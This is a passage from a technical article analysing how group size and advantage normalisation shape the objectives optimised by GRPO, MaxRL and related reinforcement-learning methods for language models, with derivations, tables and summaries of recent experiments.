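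This step relies on the responses being independent draws, so that s carries no information about the chosen response. The last step is to average over s, which follows a binomial distribution:

w(p) = sum over s from 0 to G − 1 of [C(G − 1, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(G − 1 − s) × c(s)],

where C(G − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s responses out of G − 1. The expected update for the prompt is w(p) × ∇p, however many parameters the model has. The objective is the function of p whose slope is w(p), averaged over prompts.

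For G = 4, the four values of c(s) are 1.73, 1.58, 1.58 and 1.73. The weight is then 1.732 − 0.464p(1 − p), and the objective is 1.732p − 0.232p² + 0.155p³, which is almost a straight line.

### Why groups of two and three treat all prompts alike

At G = 2, c(s) is 1 whether the other response is right or wrong. At G = 3, it is √2 for all three values of s. The weight is the average of c(s), so at these two group sizes it does not depend on the pass rate, and GRPO maximises the plain average pass rate.

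In a group of two or three answers, the standard deviation of the rewards can take only one value besides zero. It is 0.5 in a group of two with one right answer, and 0.471 in a group of three with one or two right answers. Dividing by it therefore enlarges the update by the same factor for every group of a given size that has both right and wrong answers. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing, with or without the division.

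In a group of four, a three-to-one split has a smaller standard deviation than an even split. From this size up, dividing by the standard deviation increases the relative weight of lopsided groups, which are more common for very hard and very easy prompts.

Bay and Yearick express the same effect as an identity for a single group. GRPO's update is the average ∇log π of the right answers minus the average for the wrong ones, with this difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mean-centring alone multiplies the difference by the standard deviation squared. In a group of 16 with one success, the standard deviation is 0.242, compared with 0.5 for an even split. The multiplier for the group with one success is therefore 48% of that for the even split under GRPO, but only 23% under mean-centring alone.

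### The weight at common group sizes

The table gives the exact weight for three prompts: one that is nearly impossible, one the model solves 5% of the time, and one it solves half the time.

| G | Pass rate near 0 | Pass rate 5% | Pass rate 50% | 5% relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
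| 16 | 3.87 | 3.27 | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 3.94 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| no limit | no limit | 4.59 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

Only the ratio in the last column affects the direction of training. Going from 8 samples per prompt to 16 raises it from 1.33 to 1.69. Changing the learning rate or the number of prompts per batch could not raise it.

At any finite group size G, the weight cannot exceed √(G − 1). A nearly impossible prompt comes close to this limit because a mixed group almost always contains exactly one success, whose advantage is √(G − 1). Its weight is 1.43 times that of a prompt the model solves half the time at G = 8, twice at G = 16 and four times at G = 64.

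A prompt with a larger weight can still produce a smaller update, because the update also depends on the gradient of the pass rate. In the one-parameter model, this gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.25 at 50%. Multiplying by the weights at G = 16 gives expected updates of 0.155 and 0.484, so the 50% prompt moves the model about three times as much as the 5% prompt. With mean-centring alone, it would move the model more than five times as much.

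Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a large constant would move the objective back towards the plain pass rate. A tiny constant makes almost no difference, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33.

### The arcsine objective

As the group grows, the share of right answers in it settles at p, and the weight approaches

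1/√(p(1 − p)).

This is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p), so with very large groups GRPO maximises the average of that function. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derived the same objective independently of Davis and Recht. Statisticians have long used 2 arcsin(√p) to analyse proportions, because an estimated proportion has roughly the same variance on this scale whatever the true proportion is.

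On this scale, raising a pass rate from 5% to 10% counts 1.92 times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. Equal variance is convenient for estimation, but it doesn't justify giving the first improvement nearly twice the weight. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate.

People often describe the arcsine function as GRPO's objective without mentioning the group size, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes it as a statement about the population, which finite groups estimate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave the effects of small groups to future work, but the exact sum above already gives them for GRPO. At G = 8, the relative weight of the 5% prompt is 1.33, which is closer to its weight under the plain pass rate (1.00) than under the arcsine objective (2.29).

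### Easy prompts gain as much as hard ones

Swapping right and wrong answers does not change c(s), so a prompt with a pass rate of 95% has the same weight as one with 5%. In the large-group limit, raising a pass rate from 95% to 100% counts 4.5 times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. At G = 8, it counts about 1.4 times as much. This extra weight on easy prompts might suit a developer who needs near-perfect reliability, but it does not fit the common description of GRPO as favouring hard problems.

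Hernandez and colleagues criticise GRPO for using gradient budget on problems that the model already solves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with eight samples per prompt. Prompts with a pass rate of at least 90% took up 36.4% of the gradient budget under GRPO and 10.0% under their own method. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the shares were 9.6% and 5.1% respectively.

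They attribute the problem to a weight that grows without bound as the pass rate approaches 100%, which happens only in the limit of large groups. At G = 8, an almost solved prompt counts at most 1.43 times as much as one with a 50% pass rate, so the high share on GSM8K probably also reflects how many of its problems the model could already solve.

Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to the pass rates in Big-Math, which has a realistic mix of difficulties. They estimated that prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would provide 13.9% of the total gradient under mean-centring and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, these prompts provided 14.3% under mean-centring and 17.0% under GRPO. Most of the shift towards extreme prompts therefore requires groups much larger than eight.

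### How large must a group be to reach the arcsine objective?

Bay and Yearick measure the average share of the large-group gradient that a finite group produces, which they call fidelity. It equals the exact weight w(p) divided by the limiting weight 1/√(p(1 − p)).

It is below 1 because the pass rate within a group varies around the true one, with variance p(1 − p)/G. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is a curve that bends downwards, so averaging over these variations gives a lower value than the curve has at p itself. To a first approximation, the share is

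1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)).

Setting the shortfall equal to e and solving for G gives what they call the group-size law:

G* = 1/(8e × p(1 − p)).

The next table compares the exact group size needed for three levels of fidelity with the law's prediction, which is in brackets.

| Pass rate | 90% fidelity | 95% fidelity | 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 10% or 90% | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
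| 5% or 95% | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The law is accurate when the group size it prescribes is large. It fails for small groups on very hard or very easy prompts, where all the samples in a group often get the same reward. At G = 8 and a pass rate of 5%, the law gives a fidelity of 0.67, while the exact value is 0.54. At a pass rate of 1%, it gives −0.58, which would mean that GRPO makes performance on the prompt worse, while the exact value is 0.26.

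Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform group size allocates too many samples to medium prompts and too few to extreme ones. This follows only if the developer wants the arcsine objective. A fidelity of 0.54 measures how closely GRPO's objective at G = 8 matches its objective at infinite group size. It does not measure error in estimating the pass rate's gradient, which mean-centring gets right at any group size, up to a constant.

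Using larger groups for hard prompts would increase those prompts' weight as well as make the estimates more accurate. With 64 samples for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time and 8 for one it solves 50% of the time, the harder prompt would count 2.34 times as much as the easier one, slightly more than under the arcsine objective.

### Does a small group undervalue hard prompts?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They argue that GRPO and similar methods give too little credit for right answers to hard prompts and too small a penalty for wrong answers to easy ones. Their main analysis concerns mean-centring, which is correct on average up to the factor 1 − 1/G, as derived earlier.

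The two results address different questions. Yang and colleagues ignore silent groups and ask whether, in the remaining groups, the mean reward is a good estimate of the prompt's pass rate. For hard prompts it is too high, because a mixed group contains at least one success. If the pass rate is below 1/G, the mean is too high in every mixed group.

With a pass rate of 5% and G = 8, the mean reward in mixed groups averages 0.149. A right answer gets an average advantage of 0.83. Subtracting the true pass rate instead of the group mean would give 0.95.

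Including the silent groups removes the error in the baseline. About 66.3% of groups contain only wrong answers, so their mean reward is 0. The other 33.7% are mixed, and their mean rewards average 0.149. Across all groups, the mean reward averages 0.05, which is the true pass rate. The revised version of the paper states that the error is zero without the condition that groups be mixed.

Mixed groups from a hard prompt contain more right answers than the prompt's average group, so the model can still learn enough from them even though each right answer gets a smaller advantage. In the one-parameter model, the average update from a mixed group here is 2.6 times the true gradient, which compensates for the groups that produce no update, except for a factor of 1 − 1/G.

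The condition can matter if the training program replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards these groups and samples more. If the replacements come from newly chosen prompts, each prompt still contributes in proportion to its chance of producing a mixed group, so the relative weights stay the same.

If the program instead resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, it divides the prompt's weight by the chance that a group is mixed. With mean-centring, a prompt the model solves 5% of the time would then count 2.9 times as much as one it solves 50% of the time at G = 8, and 5.3 times as much at G = 2. Group size would therefore change the objective even without dividing by the standard deviation, and smaller groups would give hard prompts relatively more weight.

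Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error within mixed groups. With this division, including the silent groups does not restore the large-group value. At G = 8, a prompt with a 5% pass rate has a weight of 2.47 instead of 4.59. Small groups therefore give hard prompts less weight than the arcsine objective does, but not less than the plain pass rate does.

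Their remedy compares each group's pass rate with a running average of the model's accuracy. On harder-than-average prompts, it strengthens the advantages of right answers and weakens those of wrong ones. On easier prompts, it does the reverse. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and improved results on harder problems in one benchmark by 3.4%. These gains suggest that the new weighting was useful, but they do not show that it removed a bias. In Davis and Recht's terms, the new weighting is another choice of objective.

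### Do the weights matter if the model can solve everything?

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice between these objectives is important. Every objective increases with the pass rate, so they all have the same solution for a single prompt. With many prompts, a flexible enough model could reach 100% on all of them, which is the best outcome under any increasing objective. They compare this to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss, two standard ways to train a classifier. Both losses favour the same boundaries when a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly. Davis and Recht accept that the objective may affect the path of training, and that its practical effects across many prompts are hard to predict.

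The argument is correct if the model can solve every prompt at once, nothing prevents this, and training continues until it does. Language model training rarely meets all these conditions.

Suppose first that a model has limited capacity. It currently solves a hard prompt 5% of the time and a medium one 50% of the time, and it can either raise the hard one to 12% or the medium one to 60%, but not both. The plain average pass rate favours the medium prompt, which gains 10 points instead of 7. Adding up the exact weights over each range gives:

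| G | Value of raising 5% to 12% | Value of raising 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.186 |
| 16 | 0.208 | 0.195 |

GRPO's objective favours the medium prompt at G = 8 and the hard one at G = 16. Solving every prompt would still maximise both objectives, but the model cannot do that.

### When improving one prompt harms another

Even a model with enough capacity has to learn all its prompts through shared parameters, so a small update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, comparing training for pass@k with training for the ordinary pass rate, pass@1. The two objectives can conflict across many prompts, even though their gradients point in the same direction on any single prompt, where the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of the pass rate p multiplied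 by k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

A prompt's *agreement* is the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient over all prompts. It is positive if raising the pass rate on that prompt also tends to raise the average pass rate. With equal weights, the sum of the agreements is never negative. If hard prompts have negative agreement and receive much larger weights, the weighted sum can become negative, and training then lowers the average pass rate.

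Barakat and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8, in five runs of 500 steps. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is positive when they broadly agree, fell from about 0.03 to −0.25. They trained only 2.6 million added parameters, which may have left the model less room to improve on all prompts together.

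This result contradicts any general claim that objectives that increase with success rate are interchangeable, but GRPO's weights probably have a smaller effect than it suggests. Pass@8 training weights a prompt with a 5% success rate 89 times as heavily as one with a 50% success rate, whereas for GRPO the ratio never exceeds 2.29.

By the same reasoning, GRPO at G = 8 could lower the average pass rate only if the negative agreements added up to at least 70% of the positive ones, because the largest possible weight is 1.43 times the smallest. At G = 64, 25% could be enough. With groups of two or three, the weights are equal, so GRPO cannot lower the average pass rate in this way.

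### Penalties and limited training time

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can keep the pass rate below 100% even if the model has unlimited capacity. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analysed GRPO in the large-group limit with the standard penalty, KL(policy, reference). At a stationary point, the log-odds of a right answer exceed their value under the reference policy by the prompt weight divided by the penalty coefficient β. Replacing the limiting weight with w(p) extends this result to finite groups.

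For example, suppose the reference policy solves a prompt 5% of the time. If β is set at each group size to the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate, so that only relative weights matter, the final pass rate is 12.5% at G = 2, 14.8% at G = 8 and 16.7% in the large-group limit. The optimum therefore depends on group size, though the differences are modest in this example. GRPO's penalty has a different form, but its stationary policy also depends on group size.

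The effect of the prompt weight also depends on whether the program applies the penalty before or after normalising. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that if the program subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, the division rescales both together. If the program adds the penalty afterwards, as original GRPO does, the division rescales only the reward, so the prompt weight changes the balance between reward and penalty.

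When training time is limited, the weights can matter even if all the objectives have the same optimum. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, so every prompt could reach a 100% pass rate without affecting the others. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of prompts had an average pass rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap could come from step size, because at the same learning rate GRPO's average update is about twice as large even for a prompt with a 50% pass rate.

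It is still uncertain whether the weights make much difference when training real language models. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point to experiments in which RLOO, which weights all prompts equally, was competitive with GRPO. That would be unsurprising at common group sizes, where GRPO's weights vary much less between prompts than the arcsine formula suggests.

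## Can extra samples be used to choose a different objective on purpose?

GRPO's prompt weights depend on group size only as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this dependence intentional in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward instead. With two samples per prompt, it maximises the average pass rate, and each additional sample brings the objective closer to the average logarithm of the pass rate.

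Supervised learning normally maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right label. This objective is called maximum likelihood, or cross-entropy when the sign is reversed. The logarithm measures proportional change, so raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 100%. Tajwar and colleagues argue that researchers use the plain pass rate in reinforcement learning only because they cannot differentiate through sampling, and that with enough samples they can optimise its logarithm instead.

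### The logarithm as a series of failures

If a prompt has pass rate p, the chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k. The logarithm is a sum of these chances, each divided by k:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Cutting the series off after T terms gives an objective of order T. The order-1 objective is p − 1, which differs from the ordinary pass rate only by a constant. At a pass rate of 5%, the logarithm is −3.00, the one-term objective is −0.95, and the eight-term objective is −2.35.

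Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the gradient at order T is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on up to T. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p, so the factor k cancels and a geometric series remains. The prompt weight is therefore

w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p.

### Dividing by the number of correct responses

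REINFORCE without a baseline sums ∇log π over the correct responses and divides by the group size, G. The expected value is ∇p for every G. MaxRL instead divides the same sum by the number of correct responses.

The gradient ∇p equals p times the average of ∇log π over correct responses, so that average alone is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. Any group with at least one correct response therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p. A group with none gives zero. The chance of at least one correct response is 1 − (1 − p)^G, so

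expected update = (1 − (1 − p)^G) × ∇p/p.

This is exactly the gradient of the series cut off at order G, though the program never calculates the series. The cut-off comes from the groups in which every response fails.

The practical algorithm reaches only order G − 1. To reduce noise, it subtracts the average of ∇log π over all G responses. Subtracting this from every group would leave the objective unchanged, because its expected value is zero. But the algorithm skips groups in which every response is wrong, and omitting the subtraction there removes the last term of the series. Tajwar and colleagues chose this version because it was simpler and worked better. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean as a baseline when training for pass@k gives the same sum without its first term, pass@1.

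In practice, the advantage is (rᵢ − m)/m, where rᵢ is the reward for response i and m is the group's mean reward. In a group of four with one correct response, that response gets +3 and the others get −1. With three correct responses, each gets +0.33 and the wrong one gets −1. GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58 in the first group, and +0.58 and −1.73 in the second. In a group of two with one correct response, both methods give +1 and −1, so they are the same algorithm at that group size.

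### Two methods with different limits

The table shows MaxRL's weight at each order, with GRPO's relative weight for a group of the same size.

| Order T | Weight, p = 0.05 | Weight, p = 0.5 | 5% relative to 50% | Same ratio, GRPO with G = T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 1.99 | 3.38 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 11.20 | 2.00 | 5.60 | 1.69 |
| no limit | 20.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.29 |

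The practical algorithm loses one order, so its ratios are 1.00 at G = 2, 3.04 at G = 8 and 5.37 at G = 16.

Increasing the group size moves GRPO towards the arcsine objective rather than the logarithm. The two objectives differ most on easy prompts. GRPO gives a prompt with a 95% pass rate the same weight as one with 5%, whereas MaxRL's weight for the easy prompt is about 1.05 at any order above 1. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts contributes to the drop in its pass@k during training.

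With large groups, the number that mean-centred rewards are divided by determines the objective. Using no divisor gives the pass rate, dividing by the standard deviation gives the arcsine function, and dividing by the mean gives the logarithm. Davis and Recht add that dividing by the variance gives approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which puts even more weight than GRPO on prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1.

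### Rejection sampling

*Rejection sampling* is an older way to train on correct answers. It generates several responses, discards the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the model on the rest as worked examples. Davis and Recht analysed a version that samples G responses, averages ∇log π over the correct ones, and skips the prompt if there are none. This is MaxRL without its baseline, and they had already derived the same objective, which is the logarithm of the success probability plus a constant and a remainder that shrinks as G grows.

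They also show that sampling until a chosen number of correct responses has appeared gives the exact logarithm. One correct response takes 20 samples on average at a pass rate of 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%. If the model cannot solve the prompt, the sampling never ends. Fixing G limits the number of samples but omits terms of the series.

### A comparison with exact maximum likelihood

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on a task where they could also compute the logarithmic objective exactly. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Cross-entropy training computes the objective directly from the classifier's probability for the correct class. In the reinforcement-learning versions, the classifier sampled class labels and received a reward of 1 for each correct label.

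With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed behind both. REINFORCE with a mean baseline barely learned, and its pass rate was still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps.

The match with cross-entropy confirms the theory, but the failure of REINFORCE is weaker evidence about the effect of the objective. An untrained classifier has a pass rate of about 0.1% on every image, so at G = 1,024 MaxRL multiplies every image's gradient by roughly 640. Because this factor is nearly the same for every image, it scales the update without changing its direction. Tajwar and colleagues tried learning rates up to ten times the one they used, far too little to offset a factor of 640. They also note that REINFORCE may have failed because the model started from scratch.

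### Mazes and school arithmetic

The maze experiment varied the group size from 4 to 128 rollouts per maze. After brief supervised training, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to solve 17 × 17 mazes from a set of one million. Each run had 9,000 steps, with 256 mazes per step. GRPO with 128 rollouts trailed MaxRL with 16 at every pass@k measured, and RLOO with 128 trailed MaxRL with 4.

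More samples make RLOO less noisy but don't change its objective, so noise alone is unlikely to explain its poor result at 128 samples. At G = 4, MaxRL's weights range only from 1 to 3, so this small change in weights seems to have had a large effect over a long run. But every method used the same learning rate, so MaxRL's larger updates may account for some of the difference.

To test training with little data, Tajwar and colleagues trained the small language model SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on GSM8K for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with 128 rollouts per problem. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them at about 30 epochs and was still improving at the end. The table also includes PKPO, which optimises pass@k directly, with k set to 16.

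| Measure | RLOO | GRPO | PKPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 27.5% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| Pass@16 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 53.6% | 60.3% |
| Pass@128 | 44.6% | 45.8% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Pass@1024 | 48.5% | 48.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |

MaxRL beat PKPO at pass@16, which PKPO was optimising, and RLOO at pass@1, which RLOO optimises. The objective that matches the final test is therefore not always the best one to train on. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining many values of k makes better use of the samples, but they did not test this explanation.

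Within MaxRL, raising the group size from 1 (in effect REINFORCE) to 128 improved pass@2048 by almost 30 percentage points. Changing the group size changes both the objective and the noise, so this comparison cannot separate their contributions.

### Larger language models

In their largest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They tested the models on the mathematics benchmarks AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva.

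MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO at pass@1 and did better at pass@k. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained base model's. Tajwar and colleagues calculate that MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k, and 7.9 to 19.2 times fewer for the 4-billion-parameter model. These speed-ups require a perfect checker to pick out the correct response, which exists for formal proofs but not for many other tasks.

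Some of the benefit remained without a checker. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered each BeyondAIME problem with its most common response, accuracy was 14% after MaxRL and 7% after GRPO. With 4,096 attempts at each of AIME 2025's 30 problems, the MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the GRPO model and the base model each solved 23.

MaxRL does not always do better at pass@1. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared it with REINFORCE when a small share of text training was mixed into reinforcement learning. REINFORCE reached 24.81% on mathematics at pass@1 and MaxRL 23.99%, although MaxRL again had the higher pass@k.

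MaxRL seems less likely to lower pass@1 than training for pass@8 alone, which lowered it in the experiment by Barakat and colleagues. Pass@8 training gives a prompt almost no weight once the model solves it nearly every time. MaxRL always includes the pass@1 gradient as its first term, so no prompt's weight falls below 1. At order 16, the largest possible weight is still 16 times the smallest, so training on hard prompts could still lower average pass@1.

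### Giving hard prompts more samples

At any fixed group size G, MaxRL still gives hard prompts less weight than maximising log p would, where p is the prompt's pass rate. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write MaxRL's expected update as the gradient of log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1). At G = 16, this factor is 0.54 for a pass rate of 5% and almost exactly 1 for a pass rate of 50%.

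Dividing by the factor would restore the balance but amplify the noise on hard prompts. Chen and colleagues instead divide a fixed number of samples among the prompts so that every prompt has nearly the same factor. For example, given 32 samples for two prompts with pass rates of 5% and 50%, their formula assigns about 29 to the first and 3 to the second, which makes both factors about 0.76. Many training programs average over responses, so the prompt with more responses would count for more. To correct for this, the method also scales down each response's advantage in proportion to the number of samples its prompt received.

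On ImageNet, with an average of 128 samples per image, this allocation raised the cosine similarity between the sampled update and the exact cross-entropy gradient from 0.43 to 0.63. On Qwen3-4B, with the same total number of training samples as MaxRL, it raised pass@512 on BeyondAIME by 8 percentage points.

### Choosing the objective separately from the group size

MaxRL ties the objective to the group size, but this isn't necessary. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) adds a second setting, an exponent γ, with a target prompt weight of p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives the pass rate as the objective, and γ = 1 gives its logarithm. Values between 0 and 1 give intermediate objectives, and values above 1 favour hard prompts even more than the logarithm does.

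As in MaxRL, a group of G samples can reach only the first G terms of a series for this weight. Zheng derives the multiplier for each correct response that makes the estimate unbiased for the shortened series. If K responses are correct, the multiplier is

Γ(G + γ) × Γ(K) / [Γ(G) × Γ(K + γ)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It equals 1 when γ = 0 and G/K when γ = 1, as in MaxRL without its baseline.

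The next table gives the weight of a prompt with a 5% pass rate relative to one with 50%, calculated from Zheng's formula.

| Exponent γ | G = 8 | G = 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 2.52 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3.38 | 5.60 | 10.00 |
| 1.5 | 5.16 | 11.25 | 31.62 |

A group of 8 with an exponent of 1 favours the hard prompt more than a group of 16 with an exponent of 0.5, so the group size alone does not determine the objective.

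Zheng also describes a version in which the developer chooses the cut-off separately from the group size, at any order up to G. A developer could draw 64 samples per prompt and still optimise the series cut off at order 8. Drawing 128 would then only reduce the noise, as it does with mean-centring alone. Group size limits which objectives a method can estimate without bias, and the developer's formula selects one of them. If the update depends only on how many responses are correct, the weight must be a polynomial in p of degree at most G − 1.

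### Is the logarithm the best choice?

Zheng argues that the logarithm is not always best. He proposes a test that compares how much each exponent improves the developer's chosen measure for an update of fixed length, with a penalty for noise. The test assumes that training on one prompt does not affect the others. Under that assumption, if the measure is pass@1, the test always selects an exponent of 0, because equal weights give the largest immediate gain and the least noise.

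This one-step calculation seems to miss something important over a long run, since MaxRL often ended with a higher pass@1 in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments than methods that optimise pass@1. Hard prompts may become useful later if early training raises their pass rates enough to produce regular successes. Zheng reports no training runs, but Tajwar and colleagues tested an objective equivalent to an exponent of 0.5, the square root of the pass rate. MaxRL matched or beat it on all four mathematics tests with the 4-billion-parameter model. They did not try exponents above 1.

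### Is it really a likelihood?

Davis and Recht argue that the logarithmic objective has no natural interpretation as maximum likelihood unless each prompt has a single correct answer. If they are right, the name "maximum likelihood" gives no reason to use the objective beyond its good results when prompts have more than one correct answer.

The doubt is weaker for a mathematics problem with one final answer. Many chains of reasoning can lead to that answer, but p is still the total probability the model gives it, just as a classifier gives a probability to the right label. When several different answers are correct, p is their combined probability, and the objective does not specify how the model should divide it among them.

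*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this precise by defining π⁺ as the model's distribution over responses after removing the wrong ones and rescaling the rest. Then −log p equals KL(π⁺, π), so MaxRL trains the model to imitate its own current correct answers, in the proportions it already gives them. Ordinary maximum likelihood instead fits the model to a fixed set of external examples.

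The omission can matter in practice. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with MaxRL on tasks that have several correct solutions. On a graph problem, pass@8 rose from 68% to about 70% and then fell to about 40%. On Countdown, it rose from 47% to about 62% and stopped improving. Each result comes from a single run. A closer approximation to log p would not address the problem, because log p is the same however the model divides its probability among correct answers.

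For any number of correct answers, the sum of log p over all prompts is the logarithm of the probability that the model would get every prompt right with one attempt at each. Maximising it is sensible if a single failure would be very harmful, but less so if some prompts are faulty or far beyond the model, since one prompt with a pass rate near zero can dominate the sum. A finite group size limits this effect because a prompt's weight can never exceed the order of the series. If the model could solve every prompt perfectly, the choice of objective would not affect the best possible outcome, as Davis and Recht also argue.

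### Rewards other than right or wrong

The derivation of MaxRL requires rewards of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pass rate determines the whole distribution of such rewards. With partial credit or marks out of ten, there is no single probability of success to expand as a series.

Tajwar and colleagues propose maximising the logarithm of the expected reward instead, provided rewards are never negative and their expected value is above zero. The advantage formula stays the same. They tested this on mazes with higher rewards for shorter paths, using 16 rollouts per maze. It outperformed GRPO on both average reward and the best of 32 attempts. They leave a full theory for later work.

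With this extension, the advantages depend on where the reward scale has its zero point. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. Adding 10 to both rewards shrinks the advantages to about +0.05 and −0.05, although the responses are no closer in quality. GRPO gives +1 and −1 in both cases. A developer who uses MaxRL with graded rewards therefore has to choose the zero point as well as the number of responses to sample.

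## What happens when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group?

Unlike the methods described so far, some newer methods make a response's reward depend on the other responses in its group. For example, they might give a joke a higher reward if no other sample uses the same pun, or a survey answer a lower reward if other samples repeat it. Subtracting the group's mean from rewards like these reduces noise but also changes the objective by an amount that depends on G. With two samples, it can cancel a diversity bonus completely.

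### Why designers use these rewards

Training a model for quality alone tends to make its answers more alike. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers to each open-ended prompt and counts how many differ in meaning. The average count fell from 5.28 before training to 2.08 after. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards can also make a model stop producing rare correct answers.

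The DARLING method multiplies a response's quality score by the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning, according to a trained classifier. Suppose two jokes in a group of four rely on the same pun, and the other two differ from every joke in the group. Each joke with the shared pun differs from two of the other three, so its score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

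Other designs reward a group for covering several correct answers. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Each response names one diagnosis, and responses that name the same correct diagnosis split one point. The group's total reward is therefore the number of different correct diagnoses it contains. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of responses by its average reward multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, so that the model keeps more than one way of solving a problem.

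Sometimes the aim is a particular mix of answers. A model that simulates survey respondents should reproduce the spread of opinion in a country, including minority views. Current models are bad at this even when they know the right proportions. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Ordinary training can also shift the mix unintentionally. When Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, rewarded a model only for correct maths answers, it drifted towards writing in Chinese on one set of problems and in Spanish on another.

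### Why subtracting the mean is no longer harmless

Subtracting the group mean is normally safe because the other responses' rewards carry no information about a given response. A diversity bonus breaks this condition because a response that repeats another lowers the other's reward, and therefore its own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that GAPO's designers defended their 2025 method, which rewards answers for being rare within the group, as unbiased because the reward does not contain the model's parameters. That is not enough, since the baseline must also be independent of the response.

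The paper works out exactly what the update becomes. It covers any reward that treats the other members of the group alike, and it uses mean-centring without the division by the standard deviation. For a response y, define two quantities:

- own(y) is the reward that y can expect for itself.
- others(y) is the total reward that the other G − 1 responses can expect when y is in their group.

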